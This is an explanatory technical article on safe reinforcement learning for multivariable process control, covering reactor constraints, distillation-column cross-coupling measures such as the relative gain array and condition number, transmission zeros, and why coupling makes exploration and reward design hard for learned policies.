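# Safe reinforcement learning for multivariable process control: constraints, cross-coupling and changes of operating regime

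## Process plants, their operating limits and reinforcement learning

Process control keeps the temperatures, pressures, levels, flows and compositions in a plant at the values the plant needs. Refineries, chemical works, steel mills, breweries and district heating networks rely on it. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves a rule for choosing actions by trying them and receiving a numerical score for the results. Over the past decade, researchers have trained many such rules to run process plants, most of them simulated. Plants have operating limits, and a reactor that gets too hot can burst. Safe reinforcement learning methods are meant to keep a learned rule within such limits. This is harder when each valve affects several measurements, and harder still when the plant changes, for instance because of a new feedstock or a dirty heat exchanger.

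### A stirred-tank reactor

A continuous stirred-tank reactor is a vessel with a feed pipe, an outlet, a stirrer and a cooling coil. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, a collection of simulated plants for testing reinforcement learning, use a version in which substance A turns into product B. When the reaction gives off heat (is exothermic), two equations describe the vessel:

$$V\,\frac{dC_A}{dt} = q\,(C_{Af} - C_A) - V v$$

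$$\rho C_p V\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \rho C_p\, q\,(T_f - T) - \Delta H_R\, V v - UA\,(T - T_c)$$

The vessel has volume $V$ and holds liquid at temperature $T$, with concentration $C_A$ of A. Feed enters at flow $q$, with concentration $C_{Af}$ and temperature $T_f$. The reaction rate is $v = k\,C_A \exp(-E_A/RT)$, which rises steeply with temperature; $k$ and $E_A$ are constants of the reaction and $R$ is the gas constant. The heat of reaction, $\Delta H_R$, is negative here because the reaction releases heat, and $\rho$ and $C_p$ are the density and heat capacity of the liquid. The last term is the heat removed through the coil, which is at temperature $T_c$, and $UA$ measures how readily heat passes from the liquid to the coil.

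The manipulated variable, which the controller sets, is the coolant temperature, between 295 and 302 K. The controlled variable is the concentration of A, whose target value, or setpoint, changes from 0.85 to 0.90 and then to 0.87 during a 25-minute run. The controller acts every 25 seconds, or 60 times in a run. In one set of tests, the reactor temperature must also stay between 321 and 327 K. Colder coolant lowers the reactor temperature, which slows the reaction and raises the concentration of A, so changing the concentration quickly can push the temperature outside its limits. If feed flow were a second manipulated variable, each of the two would affect both measurements, which engineers call cross-coupling.

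Disturbances are changes that the controller does not cause, such as warmer feed. Delays make them harder to correct. If a laboratory analyser takes ten minutes to return a concentration, the controller is correcting an error that is at least ten minutes old, and a strong correction overshoots.

Overheating is especially dangerous because heat production rises exponentially with temperature while heat removal rises only linearly, so beyond some point cooling can no longer keep up. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws on 90 accidents, describes this as the mechanism of thermal runaway and gives cooling system failure as its most frequent cause.

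### Layers of control

Plants arrange their controllers in layers, and the higher layers cover more equipment and act less often. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes four layers: field devices (sensors and valves), regulatory control, advanced process control, and production control for the whole site.

Regulatory control mostly means PID controllers. Each one takes a single error $e$, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and computes

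$$u = K_c\left(e + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int e\,dt + \tau_D\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

where $u$ is the valve position or other manipulated variable and the engineer tunes $K_c$, $\tau_I$ and $\tau_D$. The integral removes lasting offsets and the derivative damps fast changes. Nothing in the formula refers to any other variable. A loop that holds the reactor's concentration will drive the temperature past 327 K if the concentration error calls for it. Engineers therefore add standard elements around the loops, which Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, catalogues: cascades, ratio control, decouplers, and selectors that hand a valve to a different controller when a limit comes near.

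Model predictive control (MPC) usually sits above the PID loops and sends them setpoints. At each step it solves an optimisation problem over the next $N$ steps:

$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+N-1}} \sum_{k=t+1}^{t+N} \|x_k - x^*\|_Q^2 + \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} \|u_k - u_{k-1}\|_R^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k,w_k),\;\; g(x_k) \le 0$$

MPC searches for the sequence of moves that keeps the predicted state $x$ close to its target $x^*$ without abrupt changes in $u$, given a plant model $f$, disturbances $w$ and limits $g$. It applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. For the example reactor, Bloor and colleagues used a horizon of 17 steps, or about seven minutes. Many plants also run a slower economic optimisation above MPC to choose the setpoints.

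Operators choose operating modes, switch loops to manual during start-up and respond to alarms. Interlocks act without an operator, for example by shutting the feed valve when a measurement passes a fixed value. The most critical interlocks run on separate hardware, called the safety instrumented system.

### Kinds of limit

Actuators have physical limits. A valve cannot open beyond 100%, for example, and a program can clip a policy's output to the permitted range. These limits still cause problems indirectly, because a cooling valve that is already fully open cannot open further to counter a rising temperature.

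A plant can usually exceed a quality limit, such as a maximum impurity level, for a short time at some financial cost. Liquid product often flows into a tank, where a few minutes of off-specification material blend with the rest, or it goes back for reworking. Steel strip leaving a furnace cannot be blended in this way. Environmental limits depend on the permit. Many emission caps are hourly or daily averages, which allow a short peak, while some other discharges are prohibited entirely.

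Safety limits leave no such room. The European Commission lists tolerance of "occasional violations of temperature and pressure parameter limits" among the contributors to runaway accidents, with operators failing to recognise them as signs of danger. In practice, engineers set an operating limit below an alarm, the alarm below an automatic trip, and the trip below what the vessel can stand. Briefly exceeding the lowest of these thresholds is a nuisance, but exceeding the highest may be fatal. PC-Gym does not specify where its 321–327 K band would fall among them, so it is unclear how serious one violation in a thousand steps would be.

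### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning the plant is the environment. Its state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, here the concentration and temperature, together with the setpoint. The action is the coolant temperature. After every step the program receives a reward, in this case minus the squared distance between concentration and setpoint. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total over a run of $n$ steps:

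$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n\,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The expectation averages over disturbances, noise and any randomness in the policy.

A value function predicts the total reward still to come from a given state under a given policy. It matters because actions have delayed effects. For example, a burst of cold coolant may improve the concentration now but cause an overshoot three minutes later. Actor-critic methods, the dominant family in process control, train two networks together. The actor is the policy and outputs a coolant temperature, to which the algorithm typically adds random variation to try new actions. The simulator returns the next state and a reward. The critic is the value function, and training reduces the difference between its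 prediction for the current state and the sum of the reward received and its discounted prediction for the next state. The algorithm then adjusts the actor's weights to favour actions for which the critic predicts more reward, and the cycle repeats.

Bloor and colleagues trained three common algorithms of this type, DDPG, SAC and PPO, for 50,000 steps each, or about two weeks of reactor time at 25 seconds a step. All three came within 0.016 of an MPC benchmark on a normalised reward scale. The benchmark had a perfect model and perfect foresight of disturbances, so its score is an upper limit that no real controller reaches.

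Plant measurements rarely give the full state. Catalyst activity, for instance, seldom has a sensor. Designers often give the policy a history of measurements, which helps with both unmeasured quantities and delays.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, classify safety requirements by type of guarantee and by phase. Statistical safety means that the plant stays within its limits on average or, in a looser use of the term, with a stated probability. Hard safety means that it stays within them at every time step. The two phases are training, when the algorithm is still trying things out, and deployment, when the policy is finished. They judge that process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, whereas standard methods mainly offer statistical safety for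 the finished policy. These include methods based on the constrained Markov decision process, the usual formal framework, which limits violations only in expectation.

On the PC-Gym reactor, Bloor and colleagues trained one DDPG policy on setpoint tracking alone and another with a penalty for leaving the temperature band. With the penalty, the reported violation probability fell from 0.0727 to 0.0003, compared with zero for the MPC benchmark. They define this probability as a share of episodes, but over the 50 test runs they show, the smallest share above zero would be 0.02. The numbers fit a share of time steps much better, since 0.0003 is about one step in 3,000. This is an excellent result if the temperature limit is a statistical constraint, but the policy fails if the limit is a hard one.

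A small probability of violation per step can also become a large one over a long period. If a policy keeps within its limit with probability 0.999 at each step and violations are independent, a 60-step run has no violations with probability $0.999^{60} \approx 0.94$. For a full day of 3,456 steps, that probability is about 3%. Real violations cluster, so the true probability would be higher, but requiring a given probability at each step (an individual chance constraint) is still far weaker than requiring the same probability for the whole run (a joint chance constraint).

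Varying the coolant at random is harmless in a simulator, but in a plant it means experimenting on live equipment. Most researchers therefore train in simulation. The policy's performance then depends on how closely the simulator matches the plant.

### Why learned policies, and what they have to beat

First-principles models need deep process knowledge, and *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes them as impractical for large plants with many linked units and often uneconomic to maintain. MPC with a detailed nonlinear model must also finish its optimisation before the next control move is due, whereas a trained network requires only one function evaluation. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) rates online computation as negligible for reinforcement learning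 and high for optimisation-based control, with the reverse true before deployment.

MPC and economic optimisation also leave many control problems unsolved. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), many chemical processes still run on manually defined recipes with simple linear controllers, which limits their performance and flexibility. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that economic optimisers typically wait for the plant to settle before recalculating, so the plant keeps losing money if disturbances arrive faster than it settles.

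A policy trained in simulation also needs a model, which weakens the argument from modelling cost. That model must run fast enough to simulate tens of thousands of steps or more, and *Optimizing Operation Recipes* notes that detailed dynamic models can be too slow to generate the training data.

MPC is better than reinforcement learning at handling operating limits, where mistakes have the most serious consequences. Its limits enter the optimisation as explicit inequalities, so an engineer can change a limit from 327 K to 325 K and the next control move will respect it, as far as the model is accurate. A policy trained with the old limit generally needs retraining. In January 2024, Lawrence and colleagues described constraint handling as "immature" in reinforcement learning, particularly for limits on the plant's state, and "straightforward" in MPC. In their 2025 survey, Bloor and colleagues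 still count constraint handling as MPC's major advantage and find a persistent gap between simulation studies and industrial use.

MPC is also already widely installed, and Badgwell and Qin report in *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* that it has found its greatest acceptance in refining and chemicals. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, some of them at Honeywell and Saudi Aramco, report in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that practitioners want MPC to be easier to commission, monitor and maintain. A learned policy that holds setpoints slightly better but needs a specialist to retrain it would not meet those needs.

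### Operating regimes

An operating regime is a range of conditions in which the plant responds to control actions in roughly the same way. A disturbance moves the plant within a regime, whereas a change of regime alters how the plant responds, so the same coolant adjustment has a larger, smaller or slower effect than before. Each common change of regime corresponds to part of the reactor equations.

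| Change | What shifts in the reactor | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | $q$ | Less or more time in the vessel, so different conversion and speed of response |
| Feed composition | $C_{Af}$ | Richer feed releases more heat |
| Product grade | Setpoint of $C_A$ | New working temperature, where the reaction reacts differently to cooling |
| Ambient temperature | Lowest reachable $T_c$ | In summer the coolant may never get down to 295 K |
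| Fouling | $UA$ falls | The same coolant removes less heat |
| Catalyst ageing | $k$ falls | Slower reaction; unreacted A builds up |
| Equipment out of service | $UA$, $q$ or the range of $T_c$ jumps | Sudden loss of cooling or flow |

Several of these often happen together. *Optimization of Continuous Steel Annealing Operations Using Model Predictive Control* describes a furnace at Tata Steel in India where steel flow changes frequently and temperature targets change with the steel grade, as well as long delays and interacting furnace zones. Slow changes such as fouling and ageing cause different problems. They may have no dedicated sensor, and, as Himmel and colleagues point out, they leave historical data that no longer represent the plant.

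A change in composition can destroy a vessel. In one accident in the European Commission's collection, an operator apparently loaded a resin reactor with a mixture containing about 75% reactive monomer instead of the 50% specified in the recipe. The reaction ran away, the safety valve was too small to control it, and three people died.

A learned policy can also fail after a much smaller change in conditions. In another PC-Gym test, Bloor and colleagues trained policies to hold the reactor at 340 K while the feed temperature jumped to values between 330 and 370 K. Over ten such jumps, SAC's average shortfall against the MPC benchmark was 77, compared with 139 for DDPG. They then raised the feed to 375 K, five degrees above the training range. SAC's forceful corrections caused a large spike in reactor temperature, and its shortfall was 525, compared with 408 for the more cautious DDPG policy.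 This was a single disturbance on one simulated reactor, but the policy that scored better within the training range did worse just outside it.

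## How cross-coupling is measured and why it makes control hard

The example reactor has one manipulated variable, the coolant temperature, and one setpoint. Most plants have several of each. The standard teaching example is a distillation column, which separates a light liquid from a heavier one. A reboiler at the bottom sends vapour, called boilup, up through a stack of trays. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid, and some of it, called reflux, runs back down. Changing either flow to correct one product disturbs the other. More reflux makes the top product purer but carries light material into the bottom product, and more boilup makes the bottom product purer but carries heavy material into the top.

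### The gain matrix

Engineers describe these effects with a steady-state gain matrix $G$. Its entry $g_{ij}$ is the final change in controlled variable $i$ per unit change in manipulated variable $j$, with the other manipulated variables held constant. For small changes, $\Delta y = G\,\Delta u$. For a column whose top product contains 99% light component and whose bottom product contains 1%, Skogestad and Morari, in *Robust Control of Distillation Columns*, give

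$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta y_D\\ \Delta x_B\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0.878 & -0.864\\ 1.082 & -1.096\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta L\\ \Delta V\end{bmatrix}$$

where $y_D$ and $x_B$ are the fractions of light component in the top and bottom products, and $L$ and $V$ are the reflux and boilup in kmol/min, for a feed of 1 kmol/min.

All four entries are close to 1 in size, so changing either flow alone by 0.001 kmol/min changes each composition by about 0.001. But if an operator raises both flows by that amount, the two effects nearly cancel and each composition changes by only 0.000014. Raising the reflux by 0.001 kmol/min and lowering the boilup by the same amount changes the top composition by 0.0017 and the bottom composition by 0.0022, more than a hundred times as much.

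### Relative gain

Bristol proposed the usual measure of coupling in 1966. The relative gain compares the effect of an input on an output in two situations, one with all other loops open (in manual) and one with all other loops closed and holding their outputs perfectly:

$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{(\partial y_i/\partial u_j)_{\text{other } u \text{ constant}}}{(\partial y_i/\partial u_j)_{\text{other } y \text{ constant}}} = g_{ij}\,[G^{-1}]_{ji}$$

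The relative gain array (RGA) is the table of these ratios. For two inputs and two outputs, one number fixes the whole table, because every row and column sums to 1:

$$\lambda_{11} = \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{g_{12}\,g_{21}}{g_{11}\,g_{22}}}$$

*Multivariable Feedback Control* (Skogestad and Postlethwaite, 2005) illustrates the relative gain with a soft drink that must contain 20% sugar. Suppose the sugar flow controls the total amount of drink and the water flow controls the sugar fraction. With the water loop open, one extra kilogram of sugar adds one kilogram of drink. With the water loop closed, its controller also adds four kilograms of water to restore the sugar fraction, so the total rises by five. The relative gain is the ratio of these two increases, 1/5. If the water flow controls the amount instead, the relative gain is 0.8, much closer to the ideal value of 1, at which closing the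 other loop makes no difference.

For the distillation column, $\lambda_{11}$ is 35.1. When a second controller holds the bottom composition by adjusting boilup, reflux has about 1/35 of the effect on the top product that it has when boilup is fixed, because the changes in boilup cancel almost all of it. If an engineer tunes the top loop with the bottom loop in manual, the tuning will be about 35 times too weak at steady state once both loops are in automatic.

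Skogestad and Postlethwaite treat relative gains of about 5 to 10 or more, at the frequencies that matter for control, as a sign that a plant is fundamentally difficult to control. Large relative gains also make $G$ hard to estimate, because changing a single entry by the fraction $-1/\lambda_{ij}$ makes the matrix singular, so that some combination of inputs has no effect. In the column, lowering the entry 0.878 by 2.9% is enough. The physics usually ties the entries together, so one entry may rarely change alone in the real plant, but an engineer who estimates the four gains separately from noisy records can easily make such an error.

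The RGA began as an empirical rule, and Grosdidier (1986) later derived rigorous links between it and the stability and robustness of the closed loops. However, it does not detect one-way coupling. If the first input affects both outputs but the second affects only one, the RGA is the same as for two unconnected loops, yet a valve in one loop can still push the temperature in the other over its limit.

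### Strong and weak directions

Singular values measure how strongly a plant responds to combinations of inputs. The largest and smallest are

$$\bar\sigma(G) = \max_{u\neq 0}\frac{\|Gu\|}{\|u\|}, \qquad \underline\sigma(G) = \min_{u\neq 0}\frac{\|Gu\|}{\|u\|}$$

where $\|u\|$ is the ordinary length of the vector of input changes. The condition number is their ratio, $\gamma(G) = \bar\sigma/\underline\sigma$. For the column the two values are 1.972 and 0.0139, and the condition number is 141.7. The strong direction is reflux up and boilup down by nearly equal amounts, and the weak direction is both up together.

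The physical reason is the material balance: the flow of top product equals boilup minus reflux, and in a high-purity column it has to match the amount of light component arriving in the feed. Any mismatch ends up as impurity in one of the products. Raising reflux and boilup equally doesn't change the product flows. It only increases circulation inside the column, which improves the separation slightly. In the linear model, making both products purer by 0.1 percentage points takes an extra 0.071 kmol/min of both reflux and boilup. An error of a few thousandths of a kmol/min in the difference between them would undo the gain.

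The condition number, unlike the RGA, depends on the units of the variables. *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives the example of two loops that do not interact and have gains of 100 and 1. Their condition number is 100, but rescaling one variable reduces it to 1. A large condition number is therefore only a reason to investigate further, although a small one is good evidence that input errors will do little harm.

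### Why inverting the gain matrix is fragile

One way to remove the coupling is to multiply the controller's output by $G^{-1}$. One signal then moves only the top composition and another only the bottom, so an engineer can tune the two loops independently. Skogestad and Morari designed such a controller for the column. With a perfect model, each composition approached its setpoint smoothly with a time constant of 1.43 minutes.

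They then assumed that each change in reflux was 20% larger than the controller had requested and each change in boilup 20% smaller. Skogestad and Postlethwaite call errors of this size typical in process control. Flow meters and valves are imprecise, and the error applies to the change in flow, not to the total flow. The gain from the controller's two signals to the two compositions, which should be the identity matrix, becomes

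$$G\begin{bmatrix}1.2 & 0\\ 0 & 0.8\end{bmatrix}G^{-1} \approx \begin{bmatrix}14.8 & -11.1\\ 17.3 & -12.8\end{bmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries can be calculated from the RGA. The first is $1.2\,\lambda_{11} + 0.8\,\lambda_{12}$, or $1.2 \times 35.1 - 0.8 \times 34.1 \approx 14.8$, so one loop has almost fifteen times its intended gain. The other loop has a gain of about −12.8, which is too large and has the wrong sign. In the simulation, a requested change of 1 in the top composition and 0 in the bottom (in scaled units) drove both to about 6 before they settled.

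The cause is the column's weak direction. To change one composition alone, the controller makes large, nearly equal changes in reflux and boilup. The 20% errors make these changes unequal, and the difference acts in the strong direction.

Standard stability checks do not reveal this problem. The eigenvalues of the matrix above are still 1.2 and 0.8, so the complete system is stable, and with the perfect model each loop has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees. But if an operator switches the top controller to manual, the bottom controller has a gain of −12.8 and becomes unstable. Other plants can become unstable with every loop in service. In a spinning-satellite example from Skogestad and Postlethwaite, the system tolerates any positive gain in one input channel while the other is correct, but gain errors of about 10% in opposite directions in the two channels destabilise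 it.

In *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column*, Skogestad and Morari (1988) used a more realistic model of the column and again found a steady-state decoupler unacceptable when the inputs were uncertain. Other linear controllers performed acceptably despite the mismatch, so the column can be controlled if the controller does not rely on the exact inverse of the model.

### Transmission zeros and the quadruple tank

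The matrix $G$ gives only final values. The transfer matrix $G(s)$ also describes how the responses develop, where $s$ is the growth rate of a signal of the form $e^{st}$. A transmission zero is a value $z$ at which $G(z)$ loses rank. With as many inputs as outputs, this generally means

$$\det G(z) = 0$$

At that value, some combination of inputs proportional to $e^{zt}$ can drive motion inside the plant without affecting any output. This motion dies away if $z$ is negative and grows if $z$ is positive. In the second case the plant is called non-minimum phase, and a controller that holds the outputs perfectly would need ever larger inputs.

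Testing one input at a time can miss such a zero. Skogestad and Postlethwaite analyse a plant with

$$G(s) = \frac{1}{(0.2s+1)(s+1)}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1+2s & 2\end{bmatrix}$$

whose determinant is zero at $s = 0.5$. A step in either input moves both outputs in the expected direction from the start. But when one input rises and the other falls by the same amount, the second output first moves the wrong way. Feedback cannot remove this effect, although a designer can partly choose where it appears. Demanding much faster control of the second output gave it an excellent response and made the first output worse.

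Johansson, Horch and colleagues (1999), in *Teaching Multivariable Control Using the Quadruple-Tank Process*, describe a laboratory plant that makes these ideas visible. Two pumps supply four water tanks, and the aim is to control the levels in the two lower ones. Pump 1 sends a share $\gamma_1$ of its flow directly into lower tank 1 and the rest into an upper tank that drains into lower tank 2. Pump 2 does the mirror image with share $\gamma_2$. Two valves set the shares. The relative gain between pump 1 and level 1 depends only on them:

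$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma_1\gamma_2}{\gamma_1+\gamma_2-1}$$

The zeros are the solutions of

$$T_3T_4\,s^2 + (T_3+T_4)\,s + \frac{1}{\lambda} = 0$$

where $T_3$ and $T_4$ are the time constants of the upper tanks. One solution is positive exactly when $\gamma_1+\gamma_2 < 1$, meaning that with equal pump flows, more water goes to the upper tanks than directly to the lower ones. Wafi and Widjiantoro (2022), in *Distributed Estimation with Decentralized Control for Quadruple-Tank Process*, list the time constants for two valve settings, from which the following values follow.

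| | Shares 0.70 and 0.60 | Shares 0.43 and 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$, each pump controlling the tank it feeds directly | 1.40 | −0.64 |
| Relative gain with the pairing swapped | −0.40 | 1.64 |
| Transmission zeros (per second) | −0.02 and −0.06 | +0.013 and −0.06 |

Moving only two valves changes which pump should control level 1. Pump 1 should control it at the first setting and pump 2 at the second, because most of the water reaching tank 1 then comes from pump 2 through the upper tank.

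The positive zero also has a physical explanation. At the second setting, raising level 1 without a lasting change in level 2 requires more flow from pump 2 and less from pump 1. The direct flow from pump 1 into tank 1 drops immediately, but the extra water from pump 2 must first pass through the upper tank, so level 1 falls before it rises. If a controller tried to hold both lower levels exactly on target, any small deviation in the upper tanks would double about every 54 seconds until one of them overflowed or ran dry, while the measured levels stayed on target. A safety filter that checked only the measured levels would not detect this.

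This zero limits how fast any controller can work. In the course exercises, Johansson and colleagues specify loops with a crossover frequency (roughly, the fastest variation they can correct) of 0.1 rad/s at the easy setting and 0.006 rad/s at the difficult one. The real tanks responded so slowly that some students stopped the experiment to look for a fault in their design.

### Coupling changes with the operating regime

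The line $\gamma_1+\gamma_2 = 1$ separates the two valve settings. On this line, $\lambda$ becomes infinite, the system has a zero at $s = 0$, and no controller can hold the two levels at independent setpoints. In *A Quadruple Tank Process Control Experiment*, Rusli, Ang and Braatz built a version whose zero moves across this boundary over time, and they report that no linear feedback controller can control it.

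Distillation columns change less visibly. Skogestad and Morari also list gains for their column at a second operating point, where the top product contains 90% light component and the bottom product 0.2%:

$$G = \begin{bmatrix}1.604 & -1.602\\ 0.01865 & -0.02148\end{bmatrix}$$

The effect of boilup on the bottom composition is now about a fiftieth of its previous value, so a bottom controller tuned at the first point would barely react here. The relative gain falls from 35 to about 7.5, which suggests that the plant is easier to control, but the condition number in the same units rises from 142 to about 1,120, which suggests the opposite. Most of that rise comes from the choice of units, because a change of 0.001 is small for a product with 10% impurity but large for one with 0.2%. Dividing each composition change by the impurity level leaves the condition number at 142 at the first point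 and lowers it to about 31 at the second. Using the logarithm of the impurity as the controlled variable scales the changes in the same way, and the 1988 study found that it greatly reduced the effect of the column's nonlinearity.

Ordinary changes in feed can matter as much as a new product specification. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, simulated a detailed dynamic version of the column, known as Column A, over a grid of feed flows from 20% below to 20% above normal and feeds with 45% to 55% light component. The condition number of the gain matrix ranged from about 150 to 6,800 across this grid. In the low-feed corner, the matrix was close to singular, so the column had almost no response in its weak direction. A slowdown in an upstream unit may cut a plant's throughput by a fifth, which could make an already difficult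 control problem nearly impossible to solve with the same two manipulated variables.

### Pairing, decoupling and MPC

The simplest conventional approach is to pair each controlled variable with one input and give each pair its own PID loop. *Multivariable Feedback Control* recommends choosing pairs whose relative gains are close to 1 at the speed at which the loops will work, and advises against pairs with negative steady-state relative gains. For a three-by-three model of a fluid catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, only one of the six possible pairings avoids negative steady-state relative gains.

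A pairing with a negative relative gain can work for years if all the loops keep running, but its stability depends on the other loops. A saturated valve takes a loop out of service, as does an operator switching it to manual, so the danger is greatest when a plant is already at one of its limits.

The right pairs can also depend on how fast the controllers are. In a model of a pressurised vessel that separates oil and gas, the steady-state RGA indicates that the liquid valve should control level and the vapour valve should control pressure. With a delay of five seconds, the loops must be so slow that the opposite pairing works better. With a delay of one second, the original pairing is best again.

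Pairing works best when the coupling is weak. On the distillation column, Skogestad and Morari tested two equal PI loops with no decoupling. The 20% input errors made little difference, but the response to a setpoint change was much slower in the weak direction, with a time constant of 30 minutes compared with 0.21 minutes in the strong direction. This controller avoids the sixfold overshoot by correcting errors in the weak direction very slowly.

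Decoupling relies on the engineer knowing the gains and on the actuators delivering what the controller commands. If the plant already has a positive zero, decoupling can also introduce more of them into the closed loop. Partial decoupling, which cancels the effect of one loop on the other but not the reverse, avoids most of these problems.

Changing the manipulated variables sometimes works better than changing the controller. Skogestad and Morari replaced reflux with the flow of top product and left a level controller to adjust the reflux. The relative gains fell to about 0.45 and 0.55, and the decoupled response barely changed under the same 20% errors, although the condition number was still about 70. The calculation neglects the lag in the level loop, so the improvement on a real column would probably be smaller.

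MPC calculates all the moves together and needs no pairing. It can hold one variable at its limit while using the remaining degrees of freedom elsewhere, which fixed pairs cannot do without extra logic. It assumes that the model is accurate, including in the weak direction, where test data contain the least information. If the penalty on input changes is small, MPC behaves much like the inverse controller and is fragile in the same way. A large penalty makes it slow in the weak direction, and Rosenthal found no fixed penalty that worked both at the column's normal operating point and away from it. Engineers who prepare industrial MPC models often adjust estimated gains by hand to remove nearly singular two-by-two blocks, but neighbouring blocks share entries, so fixing one can make another worse.

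The advantage of multivariable control over separate loops depends on the plant. Johansson and colleagues report a student project by Grebeck that compared controllers on the quadruple tank. Centralised multivariable control had no advantage over separate loops at the valve setting without a positive zero, but a robust multivariable design gave better responses at the setting with one.

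## What cross-coupling does to learning

An engineer who knows the gain matrix $G$ can work out which moves of reflux and boilup cancel and which reinforce each other. A reinforcement learning algorithm usually has to discover this by trial and error. Coupling slows the search and causes some problems that designers of PID loops and MPC do not have.

### Exploring the weak direction

Standard algorithms explore by varying each input at random. In PC-Gym, Bloor and colleagues describe policies that draw actions from a normal distribution with a diagonal covariance matrix, so the random part of one input is independent of the random part of the other. On the distillation column, such noise tries every combination of reflux and boilup equally often, but the column responds almost entirely in its strong direction. If each flow varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, the settled compositions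 have the covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta y) = \sigma^2\, G G^{\mathsf T}$$

This gives a standard deviation of $1.97\sigma$ in the strong direction and $0.0139\sigma$ in the weak one. If the products can tolerate a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the noise in each flow must stay below about 0.0025 kmol/min. The response in the weak direction is then about 0.0035 percentage points, which an analyser would hardly detect. With equal measurement noise, learning the weak gain to the same relative accuracy as the strong one takes about $142^2$, or 20,000, times as much data.

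Moving both flows together would produce better data. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (2022), which concerns how informative recorded data are, also concludes that test inputs should suit the plant's response. However, the learner does not yet know that response, and the test is risky. Suppose a learner tries to raise both flows by 0.071 kmol/min to make each product 0.1 percentage points purer. If one flow moves 20% too far and the other 20% too little, the linear model predicts unintended purity changes of 2.5 and 3.1 percentage points.

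None of this rules out success in a simulator, where data are plentiful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) reports that a learned controller tracked setpoints on a linear model of an ill-conditioned column. The study sampled pairs of constant inputs uniformly and let the model settle for 50 steps. The resulting outputs lie mostly along the strong direction, so good tracking of setpoints among them would be little evidence of control along the weak direction.

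Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022), in *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?*, proved a related limit for linear plants. Policy gradient methods use experiments to estimate how a small change in the controller would change its cost. If an input has very little effect on an unstable part of the plant, this estimate becomes arbitrarily noisy, whichever estimator the algorithm uses. An example would be an exothermic reactor at an unstable operating point with a nearly ineffective cooling coil.

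The noise can grow exponentially with the number of states, even for some stable plants. Ziemann and colleagues use an example with two unconnected subsystems, each with its own input. The learner must distinguish this plant from an almost identical one in which the first input also slightly affects the second subsystem, because the two plants have different best controllers. This is a worst case, and real columns may be much easier.

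### One reward for several errors

A typical reward is minus the sum of the squared errors, $r = -\sum_i e_i^2$, where $e_i$ is the gap between controlled variable $i$ and its setpoint. At steady state, its slope with respect to input $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial u_j} = -2\sum_i e_i\, g_{ij}$$

Each slope combines all the errors, so it can be misleading. If both products of the column are too impure by 0.1 percentage points, both flows need to increase. But the slope is −0.0004 for reflux and +0.0005 for boilup, so an algorithm that follows these slopes will start by cutting the reflux. It first corrects the part of the error in the strong direction, which is only about 1% of the squared error. The rest shrinks about 20,000 times more slowly.

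MPC avoids this detour because it can calculate the whole correction from its model. The ratio will differ in practice because training a neural network changes weights, not flows, and modern optimisers rescale their steps, but the reward is just as flat in the weak direction.

A summed reward also hides which action caused which error. If both valves move and the reward falls ten minutes later, the critic (the network that predicts future reward) needs many more examples to separate their effects. One aid is to predict each part of the reward separately:

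$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_{t,k}\right]$$

where $Q$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $k$ numbers the parts. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, a system that explains trained policies in plain language, did this for a policy controlling PC-Gym's version of the quadruple tank. The parts were the errors in the two lower levels and a small penalty for abrupt pump changes. At the moment they examined, the policy first concentrated on level 2 and only later reduced both errors.

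Opposing setpoints make these parts compete. In PC-Gym's version, each pump sends only 20% of its flow directly to its own lower tank, so when level 1 has to rise and level 2 has to fall, both first move the wrong way and the reward gets worse before it improves. When Kim and colleagues reversed the policy's moves to stop level 1 from going the wrong way, level 2 moved further the wrong way and overall performance fell.

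Designers can change the weights in the reward, but they must then decide in advance how much of one error to accept in order to reduce another. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) had to develop a new multi-objective reward before deep reinforcement learning became viable on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with delayed effects and conflicting objectives.

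### One central policy or one agent per loop

A central policy reads all the measurements and sets all the valves. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of valves. With ten settings per valve, two valves have 100 combinations and five have 100,000. *Collaboration of AI Agents via Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a common shortcut, which is to give each action its own probability distribution. With one distribution per valve, five valves need only 50 probabilities. But this makes the random moves independent again, which is why the weak direction was hard to explore.

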